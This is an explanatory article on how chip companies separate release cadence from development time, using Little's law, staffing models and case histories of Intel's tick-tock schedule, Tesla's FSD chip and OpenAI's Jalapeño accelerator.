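# Release cadence and development time in chip design

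## What is the difference between how often chips ship and how long one chip takes?

Semiconductor companies spend years designing a leading-edge chip, yet many release a new one every year. *Release cadence*, written c, is the interval between one company's successive product releases. *Development time*, written L and also called latency, is the calendar time from the start of one chip's definition to its first volume shipment. Anyone can calculate a company's cadence from its launch dates, but development time is harder to find because companies rarely publish the date they started defining a chip.

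Take an invented company that ships one new chip every December and spends 36 months on each. The whole effort that takes one chip from definition to volume shipment is a *program*. Over five years the company's programs look like this:

| Chip | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | third year, ships | | | | |
| B | second year | third year, ships | | | |
| C | first year | second year | third year, ships | | |
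| D | | first year | second year | third year, ships | |
| E | | | first year | second year | third year, ships |
| F | | | | first year | second year |
| G | | | | | first year |

Customers receive five chips in five years, so the time between releases, c, is 12 months. The development time, L, is 36 months for each chip. The company can release a chip every 12 months because it has three in development at any moment (36 divided by 12).

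The difference matters to anyone waiting for a new idea to reach the market. Suppose an engineer thinks of a better memory system in the autumn of year 1, after the team has settled what chip C will contain. The first chip that can include it is D, which ships in December of year 4. Until then, the company releases A, B and C on schedule, but none of them has the new memory system.

### Throughput and latency

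Computer architects make the same distinction about processors. A processor that uses *pipelining* starts one instruction before it has finished the previous one. *Advanced Parallel Architecture Lesson 5* (Massini, 2017), a set of course slides that follows Hennessy and Patterson's standard computer architecture textbook, describes a chain of stages, each of which completes one part of an instruction while the other stages work on other instructions. *Throughput* is the number of items finished per unit of time, and *latency* is the time one item takes from start to finish.

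David Patterson explains the difference with laundry, in slides that appear in the University of Texas at Austin's *Pipelining 1*. Washing, drying, folding and putting away take 30 minutes each, so one load takes two hours. Four loads done one after another take eight hours. If each load enters the washer as soon as the previous one leaves it, all four finish in three and a half hours, with another load coming out every 30 minutes after the first. Each load still takes two hours. In the words of the slides, "Pipelining doesn't help latency of single task, it helps throughput of entire workload".

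Overlap can even make a single item take longer. Tullsen notes in *Pipelining*, lecture slides for a graduate architecture course, that this happens often and that the slowest stage sets the rate for the whole line. In his laundry example, the stages take 30, 40 and 20 minutes, so a load is finished only every 40 minutes, and a load that leaves the washer early has to wait for the dryer. A new chip design can be delayed in the same way if it is ready for testing while the test engineers are still busy with its predecessor. Wang (2026) warns in *Between Spark and Silicon* that higher equipment throughput in a factory does not necessarily bring forward the delivery date of any particular chip.

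Companies have a reason to overlap programs because staffing needs change during a program. Park (2008), in *Global Product Development in Semiconductor industry*, a master's thesis on Intel, describes a typical project that needs only a small fraction of its peak staff during planning and architecture but runs short of people near the end. A company that ran one program at a time would leave most of its engineers idle at the start of each.

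### The stages of one program

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026), a guide to chip-design software from the research firm SemiAnalysis, lists thirteen steps from planning to production, which fall into nine broad stages. *Jalapeño in Nine Months*, from the analyst firm Futurum Group, gives only a coarse estimate for the design stages, with each kind of work taking "quarters". For the last stretch, the electric-vehicle news site Electrek gives a range that applies to AI chips for cars.

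| Stage | What happens | Published duration | What overlaps with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Planners choose the market and set targets for performance, power and cost | Can begin early: the foundry's closest customers get process data 3 or more years before production (Wong and colleagues) | Development of the manufacturing process |
| Microarchitecture | Architects settle the chip's internal organisation | Quarters (Futurum Group) | Definition, early logic design |
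| Logic design and verification | Engineers write the chip's behaviour as code, known as RTL, and test it | Quarters for each (Futurum Group) | Each other, software development |
| Physical design | Software turns the code into logic gates, then places and wires them | Quarters (Futurum Group) | Late bug fixes, software development |
| Tape-out | The company hands the finished design to the factory | A date, with no length of its own | None |
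| Masks and wafer processing | The factory makes the masks and prints the circuits on silicon | 8–12 weeks to first silicon, or 3–4 months (Wong and colleagues) | Software development |
| Packaging | The factory mounts the silicon and connects it to the outside | Quarters to qualify a package (Futurum Group) | Preparation can overlap with design |
| Bring-up and qualification | Engineers debug real chips and stress them | 72–168 hours for an average burn-in test, months for each redesign (Wong and colleagues) | Software and board testing |
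| Volume ramp | The factory raises output | 12–18 months from tape-out to volume, for a car's AI chip (Electrek) | Continuing work on yield |

Adding up these durations does not give the development time. Futurum Group names six kinds of work that each take multiple quarters, and at two quarters each they would take three years if done one after another. The same firm considers 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out fast for a top accelerator (a chip specialised for AI calculations). That schedule is possible only if much of the work overlaps, as Wong and colleagues describe. Engineers return to the code when verification finds bugs, and they revisit earlier choices when signals arrive too late in the physical layout. Programmers write firmware and drivers months before any silicon exists, on large machines that imitate the chip at a fraction of its speed.

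The order of work becomes stricter as the program goes on. At a milestone called RTL freeze, managers forbid further changes to what the chip does, apart from bug fixes that pass a formal review. After tape-out, a change usually requires new masks, and engineers can't debug physical chips until the factory has made some.

Verification is the largest part of the design work, although published estimates of its share measure different things. *FIXME* (2025), a benchmark for AI-assisted verification, puts it at up to 70% of the time spent on front-end development, the work before physical design. Wong and colleagues put it at up to 70% of total project effort, and *Design Conductor* (2026), a technical report on an AI agent that designs processors, puts it at over 50% of spending. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, calls verification the "really long pole" in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says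 AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*. The task in that headline is converting a library of standard circuit cells to a new manufacturing process. Saving ten months on it shortens a program by ten months only if everything else was waiting for the library.

Wafer processing takes months because each wafer passes through thousands of steps. The longer of Wong and colleagues' two figures is the safer estimate for a leading-edge chip. Wang cites a 2021 account by the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade body, which said that processing took about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. Companies can pay for priority batches, known as hot lots, to get the first samples several weeks sooner.

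Wong and colleagues write that those first samples, called A0, rarely enter production, and that most teams budget time for further versions, or *steppings*. A 2024 survey by the Wilson Research Group found that only 14% of chip projects reported success with first silicon, while 75% ran behind schedule. A design-software vendor sponsored the survey and respondents judged their own projects, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Even so, a schedule that allows for only one pass through the factory is optimistic.

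Estimates of the total time to develop a chip vary widely. *Design Conductor* gives 18 to 36 months for a new leading-edge design to reach the market, with a team in the hundreds. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* gives two to three years from concept to tape-out alone. Adding Electrek's 12 to 18 months from tape-out to volume would bring the total to three to four and a half years. These are industry rules of thumb, and car chips face longer testing than most. Part of the disagreement arises because the estimates start and end at different events.

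### Where the clock starts and stops

Development time depends on which events count as the start and end of a program. The start may be the first concept, the day management funds a team, or the first line of RTL. The end may be tape-out, first silicon, a public announcement, the first shipment, or shipment in volume. Cadence is much less sensitive to this choice. If the invented company announces each chip three months before shipping it, the announcements still come 12 months apart, but development time is 33 months measured to the announcement and 36 measured to shipment.

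Tesla's Full Self-Driving chip, a processor that the carmaker designed for its own vehicles, has an unusually complete public record. WikiChip's *FSD Chip*, an entry in an online reference work on processors, dates the formation of the design team to February 2016. Counting from that month:

| End event | Date | Months elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Design released to the factory | August 2017 | 18 |
| First silicon | December 2017 | 22 |
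| Revised design released to the factory | April 2018 | 26 |
| Full production | July 2018 | 29 |
| Volume shipment in cars | March 2019 | 37 |
| Public unveiling | April 2019 | 38 |

WikiChip gives the development period as 18 months, which is correct if development ends when the design goes to the factory. The same chip took 37 months from the start of development to first volume shipment.

The first silicon worked fully, according to WikiChip, but Tesla still modified the design and sent a second major version to the factory. Tesla spent the seven months from December 2017 to July 2018 revising and then qualifying the chip. Tech Monitor also reports that full production started in July 2018. Tesla took another eight months to ship the chip in volume, and during that time it fitted the new computer to employees' cars. Some of those months may have been due to the car's schedule more than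 the chip's. The chip was not especially ambitious, since Tesla chose a mature 14-nanometre process and licensed the processor cores from Arm.

The starting date is also uncertain. In August 2018, Elon Musk told investors that Tesla had been working on the chip for "the last 2-3 years", according to MIT Technology Review's *Tesla is making its own AI chips* (2018). If it had been three years, the program began in August 2015 and took 43 months.

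OpenAI (2026) announced in June that it and the chip company Broadcom had taken Jalapeño, an accelerator for running language models, from initial design to tape-out in nine months. A summary line in the same announcement describes the nine months as "from design to production". The first description is more believable because OpenAI was still measuring engineering samples in the laboratory, so the figure probably leaves out the time between tape-out and production. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reported that the company planned to serve customers with the chip later in the year.

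Work on the chip may also have begun well before the nine-month period. When the two companies announced their partnership in October 2025, Maginative's *OpenAI and Broadcom to co-design custom AI chips* reported that they had already spent 18 months on chip designs. That suggests a start around April 2024, and a program of about 32 months if deployment begins at the end of 2026 as planned. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI to Launch its First AI Chip in 2026 With Broadcom* relayed a February 2025 Reuters report that OpenAI expected to finalise its first chip's design within a few months. It is unclear whether those early designs became Jalapeño, so 32 months is only one possible reading. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* points out that Broadcom reuses logic from one customer's chip in the next, so some of the engineering is older still.

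HotHardware reports that the next version of OpenAI's chip is due in 2028, with yearly updates after that. This would leave roughly two years between the company's first and second chips, even though it claims a nine-month design.

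## How many chips must be in development at once to ship one a year?

The invented company that ships a chip every December needs three in development at once, because each takes 36 months. The chips a company is developing at once are its *programs in flight*. On any steady schedule, their number is the development time divided by the cadence.

The rule comes from the mathematics of queues. Little (1961), in *A Proof for the Queuing Formula*, proved that the average number of units in a system equals the rate at which units arrive multiplied by the average time each one spends inside. Engineers now call this Little's law, and it applies to chips in development as well as to shoppers in a checkout line. Little wrote it as L = λW, where L was the number of units, λ the arrival rate and W the time. To keep L for development time, write N for the number of programs in flight. A company that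 starts a program every c months starts 1/c programs a month, so:

N = L / c

A simple count gives the same answer. If the company counts its programs in development each month for ten years, each of the ten chips it ships adds 36 to the total, one for each month of development. Dividing the total of 360 by 120 months gives an average of three. Programs already under way at the start or unfinished at the end make this slightly inexact, but they matter less the longer the count goes on. Little based his proof on this comparison between monthly counts and development times.

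| Development time | One chip every 24 months | One chip every 12 months | One chip every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 1.5 programs in flight | 3 | 6 |
| 48 months | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The 1.5 is an average. A company that starts a 36-month program every 24 months alternates between a year with two programs in development and a year with one.

The law holds even when programs vary in length and spacing, since L and c can be averages. It mainly requires a steady state, in which the overall pattern of starts and durations does not drift over time. A new company hasn't reached a steady state. If it starts a 36-month program every year, it will have one program in development, then two, then three before it has shipped anything.

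Cancelled programs also count toward the number in development, because engineers work on them until management stops them. They are unlike arrivals that never join the queue, a case Little considered, which the formula can leave out. Suppose the company that ships one chip a year also starts an extra chip every two years and abandons it after 12 months. Its average rises from 3 to 3.5 programs in development, while its launch dates stay the same.

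### Three ways to ship more often

Rearranging the formula gives L = N × c, so calculating the average development time requires both the cadence and the number of programs in development. Launch dates show only the cadence. A company that releases one chip a year could be taking 12 months per chip with one program in development, or 48 months with four.

Suppose the company with 36-month programs decides to release a chip every 6 months instead of every 12. It can add teams and run six programs at once. It can insert a *derivative*, a chip that changes only a limited part of an earlier design, between consecutive new designs. Or it can shorten each program to 18 months. In the table, a derivative is assumed to take 12 months. The last column is based on the assumption that a new idea may arise at any time but can enter a chip only when a program for a new design begins.

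| Approach | Programs in flight | Development time of a new design | Average wait from idea to shipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change, one chip every 12 months | 3 | 36 months | 42 months |
| Add parallel teams | 6 | 36 months | 39 months |
| Insert derivatives | 4 | 36 months | 42 months |
| Shorten each program | 3 | 18 months | 21 months |

Only shorter programs bring a new design to market much sooner. Extra teams save three months on average, because the next program is never more than six months away, but each program still takes three years. A derivative might bring a small change, such as a faster memory chip or a higher clock speed, to customers in about 18 months, but a new internal organisation would still take 42.

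Derivatives can also distort average development time. Half of this company's releases are now derivatives that take 12 months, and half are new designs that still take 36, so the average has fallen from 36 months to 24.

Customers see a launch every six months in all three cases. They can often recognise a derivative from its specifications, such as the same processor cores as the previous chip with more memory. Extra teams are much harder to tell apart from shorter programs, since both produce a new design every six months. To distinguish them, an outsider would need to know when the company started work on each chip, or how many it had in development.

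### What limits the cadence

Adding teams lets a company ship chips more often only until the programs compete for something they share. Suppose every chip needs the company's verification group for nine months and the group can handle one chip at a time. The company then can't ship more than one chip every nine months, however many architects it hires.

If the company starts a program every six months anyway, unfinished designs pile up. The second design waits three months for the verification group, the third waits six and the fourth waits nine. Customers still receive a chip every nine months, but each chip takes three months longer to develop than the one before. The company is no longer in a steady state, so dividing L by c no longer gives the number of programs in development.

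The same formula can be applied to a single stage of development to calculate how much of a shared resource a company needs. Little left the meaning of "system" open, as long as the number, the time and the arrivals all refer to the same one. If each chip spends nine months in the test laboratory and the company releases one chip a year, an average of 0.75 chips are there at a time, and one set of equipment is enough. If it releases a chip every six months, the average is 1.5, and the laboratory needs room for two.

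Emulators, the machines that imitate a chip before it is manufactured, can also be the busiest resource. A company can buy more emulators and hire a second verification group, although the new engineers need time to learn the design. It has less control over its launch partners. A computer maker that needs a year to build and test a new server around each chip can't keep up with two chips a year unless it adds engineers. Park notes that computer makers have to follow Intel's progress to line up their own development with it.

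One group can also lose the time that another has gained. An Intel manager told Park that his team had taped out a chip two months early, but the packaging team was not ready. The engineers could not run any tests without packages, so they lost the two months.

### Staffing over a program

Because staffing rises so steeply during a program, overlapping programs can save a lot of money. Suppose a program needs 50 people in its first year, 150 in its second and 300 in its third, or 500 person-years in total. A company that runs one program at a time and keeps 300 people on its payroll pays for 900 person-years per chip, 400 of them idle. A company that runs three programs, each a year behind the last, needs 50 + 150 + 300 = 500 people every year and ships a chip every year with nobody idle.

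In practice, engineers can't move between programs so freely. Park, who drew on more than 50 responses from Intel architects and managers across three projects, found that staff left idle early in a project were often at a different site from the project that needed them, and were hard to relocate. One manager complained that engineers on loan cared mostly about their home site's project. Engineers also have different skills, so one who plans a chip's architecture may be little help in debugging its physical layout.

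According to Park, Intel ran short of people late in projects partly because its development sites competed to lead the next chip, which encouraged them to promise a small team and a short schedule and then ask for more people later. Park's staffing curve for a typical project is a sketch without numbers and describes only one company in the 2000s. But a late peak in staffing is plausible for any large chip, because most of the verification and layout work can't begin until someone has decided what to build.

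A tightly staggered schedule has little slack. If the oldest of the company's programs slips by six months, it still needs its 300 people when the next program reaches its peak. During those months the company needs 800 people but has 500. The company must either delay the next chip or take people from the programs behind it, which may then be late too. Intel had a similar problem when it had to split one project across sites because, as a manager told Park, the other big sites were busy.

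### The learning lag

Overlap also determines how soon a company can use what it learns from a finished chip. Suppose a company releases a chip every c months and each chip takes L months to develop. A program that starts the day chip n ships will produce chip n + L/c. With a development time of three years and a yearly cadence, chip n + 3 is the first chip the company can plan around customers' experience with chip n.

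The number of chips that must be in development at once is L/c, rounded up when it is not a whole number. A company with 36-month programs and a release every 24 months has already spent a year on chip n + 1 when chip n ships. It starts chip n + 2 a year later and ships it 48 months after chip n.

Even n + 3 is slightly optimistic for the yearly company, because customers need time to find problems. If a problem in chip n takes six months to appear, work on chip n + 3 has already been under way for six months. Its architects may still be able to change the design, since definition and microarchitecture take several quarters. If they have already settled the relevant part, the fix has to wait until chip n + 4.

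When chip n ships, chip n + 1 is due in 12 months. Tape-out usually comes at least 12 months before volume shipment, according to Electrek's range for car chips, so the design of chip n + 1 is probably already at the factory. The company can still change the firmware and drivers, adjust clock speeds and power limits, or switch off a faulty feature. It can also correct a circuit in a new stepping, but that takes several months.

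Chip n + 2 is 24 months from shipping and perhaps 6 to 12 months from tape-out. Its engineers are probably writing and testing the logic. Until managers freeze the code, they can approve contained changes, such as a larger buffer or a redesigned block that fits in the same space. A new memory system would affect too many other parts of the chip, and the team would have to redo work it had finished months earlier.

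Releasing chips more often does not speed up learning from field experience. Over twelve years, a company with three-year programs and a yearly cadence can plan chip 4 around experience with chip 1, chip 7 around chip 4, and chip 10 around chip 7. If it releases a chip every six months, the sequence is 1, 7, 13 and 19. It ships twice as many chips but still completes the cycle from field experience to new design only three times.

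Other lessons can be shared sooner because development of successive chips overlaps. When the team on chip n + 1 finds a bug in a shared block, it can tell the team on chip n + 2 the same afternoon.

### Research on regular releases and overlapping projects

Management researchers have studied both practices, mostly outside chip design. *Time pacing* means starting and releasing products at set intervals instead of whenever each one is ready. *The Art of Continuous Change* (Brown and Eisenhardt, 1997) examines how business units at nine computer hardware and software companies managed a stream of products. Brown and Eisenhardt visited the units between 1993 and 1995, interviewed managers and engineers, and built a case history of each. The paper compares the three units with the most successful sets of projects to the three with the least successful, and leaves out the middle three.

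At the successful units, on average, more than 90% of projects were on schedule and on time to market, and fewer than 10% had problems such as repeated stops and starts. At one of the weaker units, three of five projects were behind schedule and none would reach the market on time. Brown and Eisenhardt found that managers at the successful units moved from one project to the next in a regular rhythm. They also set clear priorities, encouraged a lot of communication, and explored future markets with cheap experiments.

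This is weak evidence that a regular rhythm causes success. The researchers defined success largely as being on schedule, and a unit that finishes its projects on time will find it easier to keep a rhythm. They also relied partly on managers' ratings of their own projects. Comparing the extremes of nine cases is a good way to find ideas worth testing, but it can't show how much difference time pacing makes. The comparison also didn't test whether releasing on a regular schedule shortens development.

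The best data on overlapping projects come from the car industry. *Multiproject Strategy and Sales Growth* (Nobeoka and Cusumano, 1997) sorted 210 car projects from 1980 to 1991 into four types: new designs, modifications of existing designs, transfers of major components from a finished project, and rapid transfers from a project still under way. Companies' sales grew more when they used rapid transfer than at other times, and more than those of competitors that did not use it.

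An earlier survey by Nobeoka, covering 103 projects at ten Japanese and American car companies, suggests why. Projects that used rapid transfer, taking components from another project still in development, needed the fewest engineering hours. The engineers on both projects could share tasks and adjust each design to suit the other. Once the first project is over, engineers on the second have to use its components as they are or spend time reworking them.

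The sales result may partly reflect growing companies' ability to afford more simultaneous projects. Fewer engineering hours also don't necessarily mean fewer months, because a company can use the savings to start another project. Simon & Schuster's page for Cusumano and Nobeoka's book on the subject links overlap to speed, but it describes overlap between activities within one project, such as planning a car while still settling its concept. That kind of overlap reduces L, while overlap between projects reduces c by increasing the number in development at once.

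If each chip takes 500 person-years to develop, releasing one a year takes 500 person-years of work annually. Releasing one every six months takes 1,000, and each chip has half as long on the market before its successor arrives. Sharing components between projects reduces the total work, but engineers at Intel told Park that it also creates some. A team that supplied a component to several projects tended to fit it to its own chip first. The other projects sometimes did almost as much work as if they had started from scratch, and they began later because they had been waiting for the shared part. Nobeoka concluded that neither separate project teams nor departments organised by specialty were well suited to managing projects that share components.

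Teams working to a fixed date also have to leave features out. Park credits the on-time delivery of one Intel processor partly to its team's willingness to postpone features, including multithreading (running several streams of instructions on one core), to a later design. A feature that misses the deadline by a month is delayed by 12 months if the company ships a chip that can include it every year, and by 24 months if it ships one every two years.

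## How did Intel ship a new processor every year, and why did that stop?

For about ten years from 2005, Intel introduced a new generation of PC processors roughly every year, although its engineers spent about five years on each new microarchitecture (a processor's internal organisation). The company called this schedule *tick-tock*. In a *tick*, it moved an existing design to a new *process node*, a new generation of manufacturing technology. In a *tock*, it built a new microarchitecture on a node already in production. Nodes are named after lengths in nanometres (nm), and a lower number means a newer node with smaller transistors.

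The schedule depended on a new node every two years. When Intel's 14 nm node was late and its 10 nm node was much later, Intel kept up regular releases by revising designs it had already sold.

### A second design team in the 1990s

Intel had already halved the interval between its designs once, ten years before tick-tock. Gwennap (1995) reported in the microprocessor newsletter article *P6 Underscores Intel's Lead* that essentially one team, in Santa Clara, California, had designed Intel's PC processors, and that a new one had appeared about every four years. Intel then had a second team, in Hillsboro, Oregon, start its own PC processor, the P6, while the Santa Clara team was still working on the Pentium. The Pentium launched in 1993 and the P6 followed in November 1995.

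In a press release about the P6, Intel (1995) quoted its senior vice president Albert Yu, who said that parallel teams had "compressed delivery cycles of new generations of chips, cutting the time about in half". Yu's "delivery cycles" were the intervals between generations, not the time spent designing each chip. David Papworth, one of the P6's architects, told ACM (2023), a society for computing professionals, that the program started in June 1990 and involved more than 500 people over five years. The P6 launched 65 months after the program started.

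Gwennap dates the start of the project to late 1991, which would make it about four years long. Intel's press release puts the first work on the P6's main idea in 1990. Robert Colwell, who led the P6 architects, later wrote a book about the project. Clemson University's study questions on the book, titled *The Pentium Chronicles*, list his four phases: concept, refinement, realization and production. Both dates may be right, since Gwennap's may leave out the concept phase.

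The second team let Intel release new processors more often, but each was a smaller improvement, so performance rose no faster overall. Gwennap calculated that it rose 50% a year both from the first 486 to the first Pentium and from the Pentium to the P6. At that rate, a new chip is about five times as fast as its predecessor if it arrives after four years, and 2.25 times as fast if it arrives after two. The more frequent releases still helped Intel a lot, because without the P6 its fastest product throughout 1996 would have been a 150 MHz Pentium, while competitors were catching up.

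Intel struggled to keep even to two-year steps. It had planned volume production of the P6 for the first half of 1995, according to Microprocessor Report's *Andy Grove Talks About P6*, but the date slipped to the end of that year amid rumours that the chip was missing its performance goal.

The P6 also followed the pattern that Intel later called tick-tock. Gwennap reported that Intel would make the first version in the same process as its then-current Pentiums, and expected a version in a finer process in the first half of 1996.

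### The rules of tick-tock

Intel turned the pattern into a fixed schedule in the mid-2000s, after losing customers to AMD. By Park's account, Intel had concentrated on raising the clock speed of the Pentium 4, which used too much power. Its efficient laptop chip, the Pentium M, could not run 64-bit software. Customers preferred AMD's Opteron server chip, which offered 64-bit computing at low power. Intel responded with a restructuring that affected close to half of its projects. It also decided to use one processor core, the part that executes instructions, for laptops, desktops and servers, so it no longer had to design a separate microarchitecture for each market.

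Under the new schedule, Intel would release a product every year and a major update every two years. Every four years it would also replace the platform, the supporting chips and circuit board around the processor. A new node would arrive every two years, one year out of step with the new microarchitectures. WikiChip's *Tick-Tock* lists the products that followed:

| Year | Step | Node | Design |
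|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Tick | 65 nm | Pentium D |
| 2006 | Tock | 65 nm | Core (Merom) |
| 2007 | Tick | 45 nm | Penryn |
| 2008 | Tock | 45 nm | Nehalem |
| 2009 | Tick | 32 nm | Westmere |
| 2010 | Tock | 32 nm | Sandy Bridge |
| 2011 | Tick | 22 nm | Ivy Bridge |
| 2013 | Tock | 22 nm | Haswell |
| 2014 | Tick | 14 nm | Broadwell |
| 2015 | Tock | 14 nm | Skylake |

Some of these years run ahead of the sales date. Sandy Bridge, for example, went on sale in January 2011.

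Under this scheme, Intel never introduced a new node and a new microarchitecture in the same chip. Demerjian explains in *Why Intel’s Tick-Tock model had to die* that both tend to have teething problems, and that AMD had suffered publicly several times from combining them. Separating the two also makes faults easier to find. If a tick fails in testing, engineers can suspect the new process first, because much the same design worked on the previous node. If a tock fails, they can look first at the design, because the factory has been making other chips on that node for a year.

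The schedule also helped Intel's customers and investors plan around products several years away. Paul Otellini, Intel's chief executive, wrote at the end of 2007 that tick-tock had become "the beat rate" for the industry. Park's thesis dates from February 2008, when only Merom and Penryn had been released under the scheme, so it describes results for those two chips and Intel's plans for later ones.

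### Merom and Penryn

Before tick-tock, Intel often split the design of one chip among sites around the world. Park describes a project in which three American sites designed parts of the processor, an Israeli team supported design tools and verification, and an Indian team integrated the parts. The teams had trouble communicating across time zones, and the parts did not fit together smoothly. Intel therefore decided that only one or two sites should work on a chip, and that if there were two, they should be in the same time zone.

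Intel gave Merom, the first microarchitecture under the new schedule, to its design centre in Haifa, Israel. The Haifa team had developed the Pentium M, the starting point for Merom, and received full authority over the new chip's features, tools and methods. This saved time because the team did not need agreement from other sites.

Intel reduced the risk further with an intermediate chip called Yonah, a Pentium M with two cores on one piece of silicon. Yonah went on sale six months before Merom and was made in the same 65 nm process. Because Intel already had experience making a two-core chip of this family in that process, Merom's designers could concentrate on new features such as 64-bit computing.

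Penryn, the tick that followed, was a version of Merom for the 45 nm node. The Haifa team knew the design best but was still finishing Merom when work on Penryn had to speed up. Intel gave Penryn to two sites in California, Santa Clara and Folsom, which were less than two hours apart by road and had an air shuttle between them. Managers thought two sites could share a tick because it changed little in the architecture and could be divided into fairly independent blocks.

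The Californian teams first sent key engineers to Haifa for several quarters to help finish Merom and learn its circuits and design tools. Penryn's team could therefore build on Merom long before any customer had used it. During its own program, the team focused on improving speed and power use and getting the 45 nm process to work. Nehalem, the next new microarchitecture, used that process a year later.

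For later tocks, Intel alternated between Israel and Oregon. The Oregon team designed Nehalem. According to *Israel Inside*, a history of Intel's research in Israel, the Israeli team designed Sandy Bridge and its tick, Ivy Bridge, while most of Haswell was designed in the United States. An Intel advertisement from March 2013 attributes Haswell to the Oregon team. Customers saw a new microarchitecture about every two years, but each team's releases were five years apart, with Haifa's in 2006 and 2011 and Oregon's in 2008 and 2013.

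### About five years for each design

Glenn Hinton, Nehalem's lead architect, gave the start dates of several of these designs in a February 2010 talk, *Key Nehalem Choices* (Hinton, 2010), where he labelled tick-tock "Pipelined developments – 5+ year projects". His dates for Merom, Nehalem and Sandy Bridge appear below with Papworth's for the P6. The sale date for Sandy Bridge comes from Technion, the Israeli university that trained many of the Haifa engineers. Technion also gives 2005 as the start of that project.

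| New microarchitecture | Work began | Released | Development time |
|---|---|---|---|
| P6 | June 1990 | November 1995 | 65 months |
| Merom | 2001 | 2006 | About 5 years |
| Nehalem | 2003 | 2008 | About 5 years |
| Sandy Bridge | 2005 | January 2011 | 5 to 6 years |
| Haswell | Before February 2010 | After March 2013 | More than 3 years |

Most of these dates are only years, so "about five" could mean anything from just over four years to nearly six. Hinton also says that research for Nehalem began before 2003. The table gives only a minimum for Haswell. Hinton said in his February 2010 talk that Intel was clearly already working on the tock after Sandy Bridge, which was Haswell, but that work probably began well before the talk. The March 2013 advertisement still describes Haswell as a coming product.

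A person's time on a project can also be shorter than the project. Globes' *Intel's Sandy Bridge revolution engineered in Haifa* reports that Shlomit Weiss had overseen Sandy Bridge's development for the previous four years, which would mean she took charge about two years after work began.

Intel's recovery in 2006 depended on Merom, the first new microarchitecture under tick-tock. It appeared soon after Intel adopted the schedule only because the Haifa team had begun work on it around 2001. Intel used the new schedule to decide which projects to keep and when to release them.

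Intel released a new microarchitecture every two years, and each took five years to develop, so it needed an average of two and a half in development at once. At the end of 2005 it had three: Merom was almost finished, Nehalem was in detailed design, and Sandy Bridge had just begun. Intel developed the ticks in addition to these.

Even a tock such as Nehalem, a five-year program, could inherit a great deal from earlier chips. In 2003 Hinton's team considered extending the Pentium 4's design, extending the P6 family as Merom did, or starting from scratch. It chose to extend the P6 line, which promised lower power and less work, and accepted that programs that use one core would probably lose 10–20% of their speed.

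In 2004 the Nehalem team had to choose between more cores, hardware for running two streams of instructions on each core, and circuits that could calculate with larger groups of numbers at once. When the project began, processors with two cores were two to three years away, but the architects had to judge whether customers would want four in 2008. They chose up to four cores with two instruction streams each, and left out the third option because makers of servers and laptops valued it less. Intel shipped such circuits in Sandy Bridge in 2011.

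Hinton's team had settled most of the microarchitecture by mid-2004, but most of the detailed engineering took place from 2005 to 2007. Because so much could change in the meantime, the architects left some decisions open. They wanted the chip to speed up busy cores when others were idle, but could not yet know how best to do it, so they added a small controller with its own software that engineers could adjust late in the project. The P6 team had taken a similar precaution by including a way to correct some faults through software updates after a chip was sold.

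Architects can't protect themselves in this way against a manufacturing process that fails to arrive. Papworth told ACM that the P6 team had to predict process technology five years ahead. A wrong prediction affects how many transistors the chip can have, how fast it can run and how much power it will use.

### How the schedule slipped

The first four ticks in WikiChip's table are two years apart, but the 14 nm tick comes three years after the 22 nm tick. The tocks also slipped slightly. Sandy Bridge went on sale in January 2011, and Haswell, the next tock, was still not available in March 2013, more than two years later.

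Each new node was harder to introduce than the last. At 22 nm, Intel also changed the transistor from a flat structure to a raised one, which it called tri-gate. AnandTech's *Intel’s ‘Tick-Tock’ Seemingly Dead, Becomes ‘Process-Architecture-Optimization’* attributes the end of tick-tock to the growing difficulty of ticks as nodes became smaller and more complex.

Intel started making its first 14 nm processors in 2014. AnandTech's *Intel Reports Q4 FY 2015 Results* calls the changeover slow by Intel's standards, because by November 2015 14 nm chips made up just over half of unit sales in its PC division and many Skylake models were scarce. In an investor document for fiscal 2014, Intel still called its schedule tick-tock but had already loosened the description, promising a new microarchitecture "approximately every two to three years".

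Intel had also begun to fill gaps in its release schedule with revised products. PC Gamer's *Intel ends "tick-tock" chip development model* cites Devil's Canyon, a refresh of Haswell, as an early sign of the change.

Intel formally ended its two-step "tick-tock" cycle in its annual report for 2015, published in early 2016. It told investors that it expected to use its 14 nm and 10 nm nodes for longer, while still "meeting the yearly market cadence for product introductions". It would follow Skylake with a third 14 nm product, Kaby Lake, which had improved performance but no new microarchitecture. The new three-step sequence became known as *process-architecture-optimization*: a new node, then a new microarchitecture, then a refinement of that microarchitecture.

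Under this plan, Intel would still launch a processor every year, but only one launch in three would bring a new microarchitecture. If an idea had to wait for the next new design, work on that design would begin an average of 18 months later, compared with 12 months under tick-tock. Development would then take five years.

The plan proved too optimistic. According to PC Gamer, Intel intended to release its first 10 nm chip, Cannon Lake, in 2017, a new 10 nm microarchitecture called Ice Lake in 2018, and a refinement called Tiger Lake in 2019. Fox Business' *Did Intel Corporation Just Redefine "Tick-Tock"?* calculated that even if Ice Lake arrived on time, it would come almost two and a half years after Skylake, and suggested that three years was more realistic. Cannon Lake appeared in 2018 in very small numbers. Ice Lake reached laptops in 2019, four years after Skylake, and Tiger Lake followed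 in 2020.

Desktop buyers waited longer for a new core design, about five and a half years from Skylake in 2015 to March 2021. In between, Intel sold them Kaby Lake, Coffee Lake, a refreshed Coffee Lake and Comet Lake. All four used 14 nm and essentially the same core design as Skylake, although Intel raised clock speeds and increased the maximum number of cores from four to ten. *Intel to Revive ‘Tick-Tock’ Model, Unquestioned CPU Leadership Performance in 2024/2025* (Cutress, 2021) describes the result as tick, tock and then three optimizations.

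### Finished designs with nowhere to go

A late node delayed more than the chip that should have introduced it. Suppose a company plans a tick on a new node in year 1, a new microarchitecture on the same node in year 2, a tick on the next node in year 3, and another new microarchitecture in year 4. If the first node is two years late and the factory still needs two years to develop the next one, all four products move back by two years. Both microarchitecture teams may finish on schedule, but their chips ship two years late, so a design that was planned to take five years from start to first shipment takes seven.

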